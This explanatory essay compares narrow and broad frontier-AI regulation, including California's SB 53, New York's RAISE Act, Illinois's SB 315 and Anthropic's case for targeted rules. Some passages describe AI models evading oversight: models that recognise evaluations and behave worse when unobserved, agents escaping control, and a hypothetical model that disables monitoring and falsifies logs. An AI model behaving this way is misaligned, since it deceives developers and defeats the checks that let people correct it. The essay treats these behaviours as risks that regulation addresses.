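# Narrow and broad regulation of frontier AI, and what voluntary industry measures can do

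## What makes an AI rule narrow or broad?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, government programmes and company promises that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models and the firms that build them. Governments began writing such rules in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and the rules vary widely in scope. California's main statute applies to a few developers and concerns disasters that injure or kill dozens of people or destroy a billion dollars of property. The European Union's AI Act applies to developers, importers, distributors and ordinary businesses that use AI, and it counts a breach of fundamental rights as a serious incident, as it does a death. Policy writers call rules like California's narrow, or targeted, and rules like the EU's broad. A rule's scope determines who bears its costs and which dangers it can address.

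### Models, compute and the firms involved

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as drafting contracts, writing software and answering chemistry questions. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples from March 2025, though any such list goes out of date within months. Legal texts use other terms for roughly the same class. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a 2023 US executive order used "dual-use foundation models" and the EU AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and that these terms are not synonyms.

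Laws usually identify these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes it from FLOPS, the number of operations hardware performs per second, though even policy papers confuse the two. The 2023 order used both measures. It set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes, another for computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster sustaining exactly that speed would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

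A developer trains a model, and a deployer uses it in a product or a decision. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the EU's definitions, calls the developer a "provider" and adds a "downstream provider", which builds someone else's model into its own system. Suppose OpenAI trains a model, a software firm builds a tool on it that sorts job applications, and a supermarket chain hires with the tool. OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software firm is a downstream provider and the supermarket is a deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is none of these, because the EU's act leaves out personal use. California's 2025 statute, SB 53, instead uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to others, so there the developer does the deploying.

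### Firms, models, uses and harms

A rule can cover some or all of the firms in that chain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules up to June 2026, finds that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties on developers alone. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have bound auditors and the operators of computing clusters. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have covered developers and, further down the chain, distributors and all businesses using AI except small ones.

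Firms that modify other companies' models need a separate rule. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that, under the EU's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A hospital that fine-tunes a large model on its own records will almost never come close to that threshold.

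The choice of which models a rule covers can change the size of the regulated group from hundreds to a handful. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much compute went into notable models. In 2025, The Stack, a technology news site, reported Epoch's count for the lowest European compute threshold. CSIS reported Epoch's counts for the higher thresholds in May 2026.

| Training compute above | What the line marks | Models above it, by Epoch AI's estimates |
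|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | A general-purpose model in the EU's guidelines, if it can generate language, images or video | At least 201 |
| 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk in the EU's act | About 18 |
| 10^26 FLOP | A frontier model in SB 53 | 3 |

The bottom figure is best read as a minimum because developers seldom publish their compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's o1 and o3 crossed 10^26.

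Legislators can also narrow a rule with financial thresholds. SB 1047 added a training cost of $100 million to its compute test. SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places a few duties on every "frontier developer", defined as anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places many more on a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

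A rule can apply to what people do with AI, regardless of the model they use. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the British government proposed in 2022 to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and left the work to existing regulators. The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) argues that calls for comprehensive regulation conflate the application of AI within a country, which he thinks governments can feasibly regulate, with the development of ever more capable systems, where he thinks traditional regulation is much weaker. Rules based on use can be very narrow, such as a rule on police use of face recognition, or very broad. HB 1709 would have covered any AI decision with a material effect on someone's access to a job, a loan, insurance, health care or schooling.

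Then there are the harms. SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
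- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition would not cover a medical chatbot whose bad advice killed sixty patients one at a time. Under EU rules, one such death is a "serious incident", and so is serious harm to property or the environment.

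A rule can be narrow on one of these dimensions and broad on another. The EU act's top tier for general-purpose models, for example, covers few firms, since "a handful of companies," in the European Commission's words, develop such models. But those companies must assess a broad range of risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, so they have far more to look for than under SB 53. Calling the whole act "broad" hides this difference, and much of the dispute over European regulation concerns other parts of the act.

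### Thresholds as proxies for danger

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, devote a chapter to how a law should set thresholds. They define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Thresholds are common outside AI. American labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely.

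Any threshold is crude because it draws a sharp line through a risk that usually rises gradually. Nobody can yet measure an AI model's danger with much confidence either, so lawmakers use a proxy that they hope correlates with it. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible proxies into properties of the developer (such as staff), the resources used to build the model (compute or money), the model's results on tests, and its impact once released (number of users). They ask when each quantity becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether an outsider could check it.

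Timing matters because the possible criteria for a rule can be measured at different stages. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. By then, a duty about the handling of training data comes too late. Without outside checks, firms may also decide that a rule does not apply to them. The report cites an earlier New York AI policy that left this judgement to the firms and met "widespread null compliance".

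Compute is popular mainly because it does well on timing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the burden more concretely, noting that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs and that each does so once or twice a year.

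Compute has been getting worse as a proxy for danger, though, and it errs in both directions. It can miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and that it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Models of this kind improve when they are given more computing power during use, known as inference compute, which a count of training operations doesn't include. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found none that ties an obligation to inference.

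A fixed compute threshold also eventually covers models that are no longer near the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that rate, a threshold set exactly at the frontier would be a tenth of frontier compute after about 20 months, and less advanced developers would start to cross it.

It is also debatable which compute should count toward the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include a failed run that the developer had to restart, or the compute used to generate artificial training data. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training after the main run), but its definition does not mention artificial data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no regime has set up an independent technical way to verify the figure a developer reports.

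Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating dangerous capabilities directly, instead of through a proxy, would give developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring a developer under the law. They propose covering companies instead, for instance any that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Company budgets change more slowly than training methods, so this threshold should need updating less often, but it could miss a new company that spends less. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek when they warn against tests of company size, and they also worry that such tests would cover huge firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. A test of AI spending addresses the second problem much better than the first.

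Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some would avoid them and others would combine them with more direct measures of risk. The California report advises using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find the models worth a closer look. European law is fairly similar. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that passes 10^25 is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. California fixed 10^26 in the statute and told its Department of Technology to send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting by January 2027.

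### Scope is separate from stringency

You can infer little about how strict a rule is from how many people it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, say their own scheme is compatible with requirements ranging from light to strict. The rules in this table are invented.

| | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | The five largest AI developers must publish a yearly safety report | The five largest AI developers need a government licence before each training run |
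| **Broad** | Every firm must tell customers when they are talking to an AI | Every firm needs government approval before it uses AI in any decision about a person |

People who ask for "light-touch" regulation may want either the left-hand column or the top row, and these are different requests. A mild, broad rule can even cost more in total than a harsh, narrow one. If the notice duty cost a million firms $300 each, the bill would be $300 million; if the licence cost five developers $20 million each, it would be $100 million, before counting the value of any model that arrived late. (These figures are invented too.)

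California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, and SB 53, which was enacted, differ mostly in stringency. Both start from models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish and follow their own safety plans.

### Instruments and dates

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that courts or agencies can enforce with penalties. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its conduct without being legally required to. In co-regulation, companies or private bodies write or check the detailed rules and the state enforces them. In a variant discussed in Lawfare, an industry body would itself enforce binding rules on every frontier developer, subject to appeal to a supervising government agency and then to federal court.

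The main events, with dates from CSIS and the European Commission:

- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **May 2024:** Leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- **August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **September 2025:** Governor Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** Governor Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.

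## What is the argument for narrow rules, and what do its critics say?

The best-known argument for narrow rules comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would itself be subject to the rules. The company set out the argument in *The case for targeted regulation* (2024), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller version in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Both texts call for legislation. Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, and Amodei thinks competition will make it increasingly hard for companies to put safety first unless the law requires it. They differ from many other supporters of regulation on how much the law should require now.

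### The argument step by step

Neither text numbers its premises, but together they amount to this:

1. Nobody knows whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, or how soon.
2. A company that acts voluntarily binds only itself. A law also compels people who doubt the danger, and they may be right.
3. Compulsion can destroy economic value.
4. Rules often backfire, especially when the technology is changing quickly.
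5. Overreach provokes a backlash, which makes later rules harder to pass.
6. Governments should therefore begin with the least burdensome rule that does the job, and tighten it as evidence of danger arrives.

In practice, both texts would begin with transparency. Anthropic proposed that the law require developers to publish a safety framework and the results of risk tests on each new generation of models, with some way to verify what they publish. Its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses "if-then" rules. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must apply certain safeguards. Models without the capability don't need these safeguards.

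Most of these premises support a mild rule more than a narrow one, since a light disclosure duty could apply to every firm in the country. The case for covering only a few models depends on a separate argument, which Anthropic makes against regulating AI by its uses. A general chatbot can write code for one customer and help another plan an attack, so a regulator cannot easily classify it by use. The underlying model is the easiest thing to track because building it takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

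The rules Amodei calls "surgical" can also be strict. His example of a simple rule that works is the export control on advanced chips, which forbids companies to sell to willing buyers. He also thinks the time for a targeted law on AI and biological weapons may be close. His principle is to match the burden to the evidence, and anyone who cites it as a reason for hardly regulating at all overlooks that it also supports heavier rules when the evidence is strong.

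### What evidence would test the premises

Researchers can study the danger empirically, through controlled trials that compare what novices achieve with and without a model's help, and through reports of incidents outside the laboratory. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making a biological weapon. This is a company's estimate about its own products, and it leaves much uncertain. But uncertainty alone is not a reason to prefer a mild rule, because even a small chance of a million deaths can justify an expensive precaution.

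Few people would deny that compulsory rules can destroy value, but they disagree about how much. Economists could estimate the loss by comparing investment, release dates and prices at firms just above and just below a legal threshold, although a law that covers three or five companies gives them very little to compare.

Neither text gives a count to support the claim that rules often backfire. A fair test would sample technology rules without regard to how they turned out and count how many made the original problem worse. Amodei's evidence is Anthropic's experience with its own policy, where he says the company repeatedly drew lines that looked "silly in retrospect". This shows that rules can be too rigid, but not that they made any model more dangerous. The policy was also voluntary, so badly drawn lines are not unique to law. But Anthropic could revise its policy about a year after adopting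 it, without asking a legislature.

The evidence that milder rules avoid backlash is mixed. In their favour, SB 1047 failed in 2024, while the milder SB 53 passed a year later with Anthropic's support. Amodei also blames alarmists for the swing against safety policy after 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the swing came mainly from a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. Events in Utah give him some support. A bill there, HB 286, used the same compute threshold as SB 53 and also reserved its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. In February 2026 the White House declared itself "categorically opposed" to it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died in the state senate. A mild rule may therefore be easier to pass than a harsh one, but it does not placate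 organised opponents.

### Voluntary and compulsory action

Amodei calls voluntary safety measures "a no-brainer" and treats legislation as a much more serious step. If Anthropic pays for a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary, it bears the cost itself and can stop whenever it likes. A law requiring the same safeguard also makes firms that never believed in the danger pay for it, and they cannot stop until the legislature changes the law.

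The freedom to stop also makes voluntary measures unreliable. Amodei gives the example of classifiers, separate programs that detect and block a model's output when it would help someone make a biological weapon. They account for nearly 5% of running costs on some of Anthropic's models. Any company can save that money by dropping its classifiers, whatever its rivals do, but everyone is in more danger if all the companies drop them. Amodei calls this a prisoner's dilemma and accepts that no single company can solve it.

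His comparison also leaves out the public. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the people who fall ill never agreed to that risk. Harlan Stewart, a critic whom thezvi quotes, accuses the AI industry of reversing the burden of proof. He argues that companies should have to show that their projects will not destroy the world, but instead they ask for definitive proof of disaster before they will change course. On this view, a company that releases a risky model already imposes a burden on unwilling people, and a law would only change who carries it.

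The best reply is that delay also harms people. Anthropic expects AI to lead to new medical treatments, and a patient who dies waiting for one did not consent to the rule that delayed it. Consent therefore cannot settle the question alone, and the size and likelihood of each harm also matter. But this reply weakens Amodei's asymmetry too, because it judges action and inaction by the same standard. If anything, the lack of consent counts more heavily against the companies, because voters can remove legislators who compel the wrong thing but have no such power over a developer.

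### Harms that are already happening

Civil-rights groups object that narrow rules cover too few harms. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) describes AI systems that advised landlords to exclude qualified Black and Latino renters, and others that wrongly ended public benefits for people with disabilities. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers none of these harms. The coalition, which has more than 240 member organisations, wants compulsory bias testing and "disparate impact" liability, which lets people sue over a discriminatory result without proving that anyone intended it. The coalition represents people affected by such decisions, and the letter's signatories include the AFL-CIO and other unions, whose members' jobs are at stake.

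Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that supports regulation, makes a similar argument. In ABC News' *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California*, she welcomed the attempt to prevent harm before products reach the market, but said that biased algorithms for setting pay and granting access to health care remained unaddressed. In the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech Moves Fast. DC Doesn’t*, she also argued that fear of future harms can distract from present ones.

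Eight members of Congress from California raised this objection when they asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called it "bad-faith whataboutism" in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. According to the magazine, California already had laws against deceptive AI in elections, non-consensual deepfakes and discrimination in employment.

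Anthropic says its proposal is for risks that existing regulation handles poorly and that appear in the largest models. A legislature that passes a law about weapons can still pass another about hiring.

This answer may not hold, however, if federal law preempts state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have let the federal government displace state AI laws for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, warned that the draft could block state laws on privacy and discrimination as well as on AI safety. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), campaign groups agreed that the largest developers should have to be transparent, but called the ban on state regulation "the heart of this proposal"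 and the rest "wrapping". If a narrow federal rule displaces broader state ones, the critics are right that it leaves present harms unaddressed.

The two sponsors' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is more limited. It would displace new state duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but leave general laws and rules for deployers alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's bill, suggests a similar division in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Washington would deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states would keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud. A narrow federal rule and broader state rules could coexist under such an arrangement.

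### Evidence that arrives too late

Starting with narrow rules and tightening them later works only if the warning comes before the catastrophe and legislators act on it in time. According to the International AI Safety Report, quoted in an analysis for the California State Assembly, early measures might prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities jump suddenly. On biological weapons, thezvi argues that people find out only afterwards that things have gone too far, and that the first successful attack could be among the worst because the damage from attacks varies enormously. Stewart adds that Amodei expects superhuman AI within years but counts on having time for trial and error.

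Amodei argues that transparency rules provide the warning, because developers test for dangerous capabilities before anyone has used them to do harm, and publish the results. He also says that if truly strong evidence of danger emerges, the rules should be strong too. But this relies on the tests working, and a model may produce a reassuring result only because it noticed the test. Amodei himself reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's evaluations as tests. When researchers altered another model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

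Legislators have also been slow. Anthropic's eighteen months ended in the spring of 2026. California and New York had passed laws by then, but Congress had not, and it still had not by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In the meantime, AI agents had escaped their developers' control in several security incidents, and Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. Some warning came before any catastrophe, which supports his approach, but the failure to pass the federal law that was supposed to follow is a reason not to rely on that approach.

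Some safety campaigners accept narrow laws as a first step. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman (2025) applauded SB 53 on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and said demand for stronger legislation was growing.

### Rules that suit the companies

Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy a "prototype" for regulation and asked governments to require similar policies of all frontier developers. It had published its own in September 2023, so such a law would require little that it was not already doing. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and innovation at the University of Texas School of Law, advises readers of Amodei's essay to remember that Amodei has a financial stake. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, also warns that high compliance costs favour established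 firms. Other developers have also sought rules that suit them. After SB 53 passed, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat it as compliant because it had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, The New Republic reports.

Amodei answers that the narrow statutes spare small companies. He overstates this when he writes that SB 53 does not apply at all to firms with less than $500 million in revenue, because a few of its duties cover every frontier developer. Frazier notes that startups also dispute how much the revenue threshold protects them. Still, a law that places its main duties on the richest developers is a poor way to keep newcomers out, and its rules can restrain careless companies even if they add no expense for careful ones.

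A more revealing test is whether a company supports rules that go against its own interests, and accounts of Anthropic's record on this differ. thezvi says Anthropic used calls for surgical intervention to argue against SB 1047, a bill he considers surgical. Anthropic says it viewed the bill positively overall but found it imperfect.

The argument resumed in October 2026, when Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft federal bill based on the stricter proposals it made in June. According to CNA, the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. It would also override some state laws. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes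 that AI-powered fraud would not be grounds for blocking a model, and that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom he quotes, thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, but says a company might reasonably want to limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic has some reason to fear this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks in June. The draft is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive, since either dislike of regulation or fear of this administration could have produced the same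 clauses.

### The case for waiting

Other critics think even narrow rules come too soon or demand too much. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, said SB 53 risked "stifling frontier model development without adequately improving safety". NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Governor Hochul to veto New York's bill. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) reports both objections. Both groups represent companies with an interest in avoiding new duties. The Computer & Communications Industry Association has a more moderate position. Keith reports that its head, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December 2026 that the aim was a single national approach and that preemption was not an end in itself.

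Frazier, who does not speak for a trade association, would have governments intervene only against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". He wants laws to include money for measuring their effects and sunset clauses, which make a law lapse unless the legislature renews it. But he grants that some facts about how AI companies train their models are probably essential to good policy, and that the companies have no clear business reason to disclose them. This is a strong argument for at least one narrow rule, because if regulators must wait for proof, somebody has to be required to supply the evidence.

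A sceptic could still say that existing law is enough. People can already sue developers. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT, is suing OpenAI, which says he misused the chatbot. Courts can also order companies to stop doing things. Thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode who worked on SB 53, objects to Anthropic's draft partly because it would take some of that power away from state courts.

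Liability has an advantage over regulation because nobody has to predict the danger in advance, but it is much less suited to catastrophes. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Victims of an attack may also struggle to prove which model the attacker used or what its developer knew. A disclosure law would help show what the developer knew, because a court deciding whether a developer was careless needs to know what the developer tested for and what it found.

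## What do the narrow statutes require, and of whom?

By December 2026 three American states had enacted narrow laws on frontier AI: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The laws mainly require disclosure. Much of their wording is identical, but they differ in how quickly a developer must report an accident, whether anyone checks its claims, and how large the fines are. All three are much milder than the California bill that preceded them.

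### SB 1047, the bill that failed

SB 1047 covered few models but required a lot of the companies that built them. Its main threshold was 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, and CSIS notes a second tier for models fine-tuned at a cost of at least $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent mass casualties, damage of $500 million or more, and other grave threats to public safety.

Its most controversial requirement was that developers be able to shut down a model, including copies and lightly modified versions. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers, including contractors. Companies that rented out computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time, and EU legislators never considered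 a mandatory shutdown capability.

Governor Newsom nevertheless criticised the bill in his veto message for covering too little. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later has the same compute threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with large revenues, so it is open to the same criticism. The legislature more or less conceded this when it wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need another law.

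### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 briefing by the law firm Goodwin). Its central duty falls on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text archived by AGORA, they must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside evaluators. The framework must also explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use.

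The law leaves the content of these policies to the developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, describes a duty to explain "whether and how" a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that never uses outside evaluators could comply by saying so. But a developer must follow whatever framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the promises modest.

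Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report no later than the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every developer's report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

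The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, from harm to which the developer's model did not materially contribute, and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, so a $10 billion stock market loss caused by a model would not by itself meet the definition.

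Accidents have a separate definition. A "critical safety incident" takes one of four forms:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

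Any frontier developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. Suppose an AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's servers, causing $40 million in damage but injuring nobody. The developer would probably have to report this only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the last item describes. According to the committee's analysis, legislators deliberately narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

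SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The act does not cover contractors, whom SB 1047 would have protected.

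The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in that group, one maximum penalty would equal 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier draft had a maximum penalty of $10 million, a revenue threshold of $100 million and compulsory independent audits from 2030. According to the committee's analysis, legislators changed all three to meet opponents' concerns. Another analysis for the California State Assembly describes an amendment that would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency. This was a much weaker version of SB 1047's most controversial duty, and the final law omits it too.

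### A year under SB 53

Suppose a fictional company called Larkspur had $2 billion in revenue in 2025 and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. When SB 53 takes effect in January 2026, Larkspur must have a framework on its website. In the framework, Larkspur promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons.

In May Larkspur releases a new model and, the same morning, publishes a transparency report that summarizes the laboratory's results. Nobody in the state government has to approve the model or read the report first. If the laboratory had found something alarming, SB 53 would not itself have blocked the release, though Larkspur's own framework might have.

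On August 3 engineers discover that a copy of the model, while doing routine programming inside the company, has been switching off a monitoring tool and writing false log entries to hide it. Nobody was testing the model for such behaviour. Larkspur's safety team concludes that the model has shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe, so the company has until August 18 to tell the Office of Emergency Services. A less candid team might have decided that the risk had not materially increased, and reported nothing. If an engineer on that team reasonably believed the company was breaking the law, she could have reported this to the attorney general, and SB 53 would have protected her from retaliation.

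By October Larkspur has decided that outside testing takes too long, and it changes its framework so that the laboratory will test only one model a year. It has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law sets no standard for the justification, and no official can reject the change. Releasing a model without the test in September, while the old promise still applied, would have broken the law and risked a penalty of up to $1 million, but in November Larkspur can legally release the same model untested by the laboratory.

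### What New York and Illinois changed

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the original text with one closely modelled on SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final act omits the original's third-party audits and whistleblower protection and sets smaller fines. CSIS calls the loss of whistleblower protection a missed opportunity because it considers such rules cheap and highly effective.

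In other respects New York's law is stricter than California's. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it cannot delay the report by prolonging its investigation. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's contacts and main owners, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. Filing is a form of registration and involves no judgement of whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

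A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and the large developers will share its costs. The office can write rules to implement the act and can consider further reporting requirements, including what developers must disclose after an incident, so New York can ask for more information without another statute. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

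Illinois went furthest in checking what developers claim. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act had included audit duties, but these proved vulnerable to industry opposition, according to CSIS. The Illinois bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so legislators of both parties were willing to vote for audits.

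Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

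The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, published the required reports and gave the right people enough authority to carry out the rules. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. But an audit would expose a company like Larkspur if it quietly broke a promise, a breach that outsiders might otherwise never discover. In California, an outsider would have to rely on a whistleblower or on an attorney general who already had suspicions.

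Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law also imposes stronger duties regarding internal whistleblower reports and bans AI regulation by the state's cities and counties. SB 53 overrides local rules too, but only those specifically about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The Illinois penalties in the table come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). CSIS lists a 15-day reporting deadline for Illinois, but the bill's text gives 72 hours.

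| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| **Main duties fall on** | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
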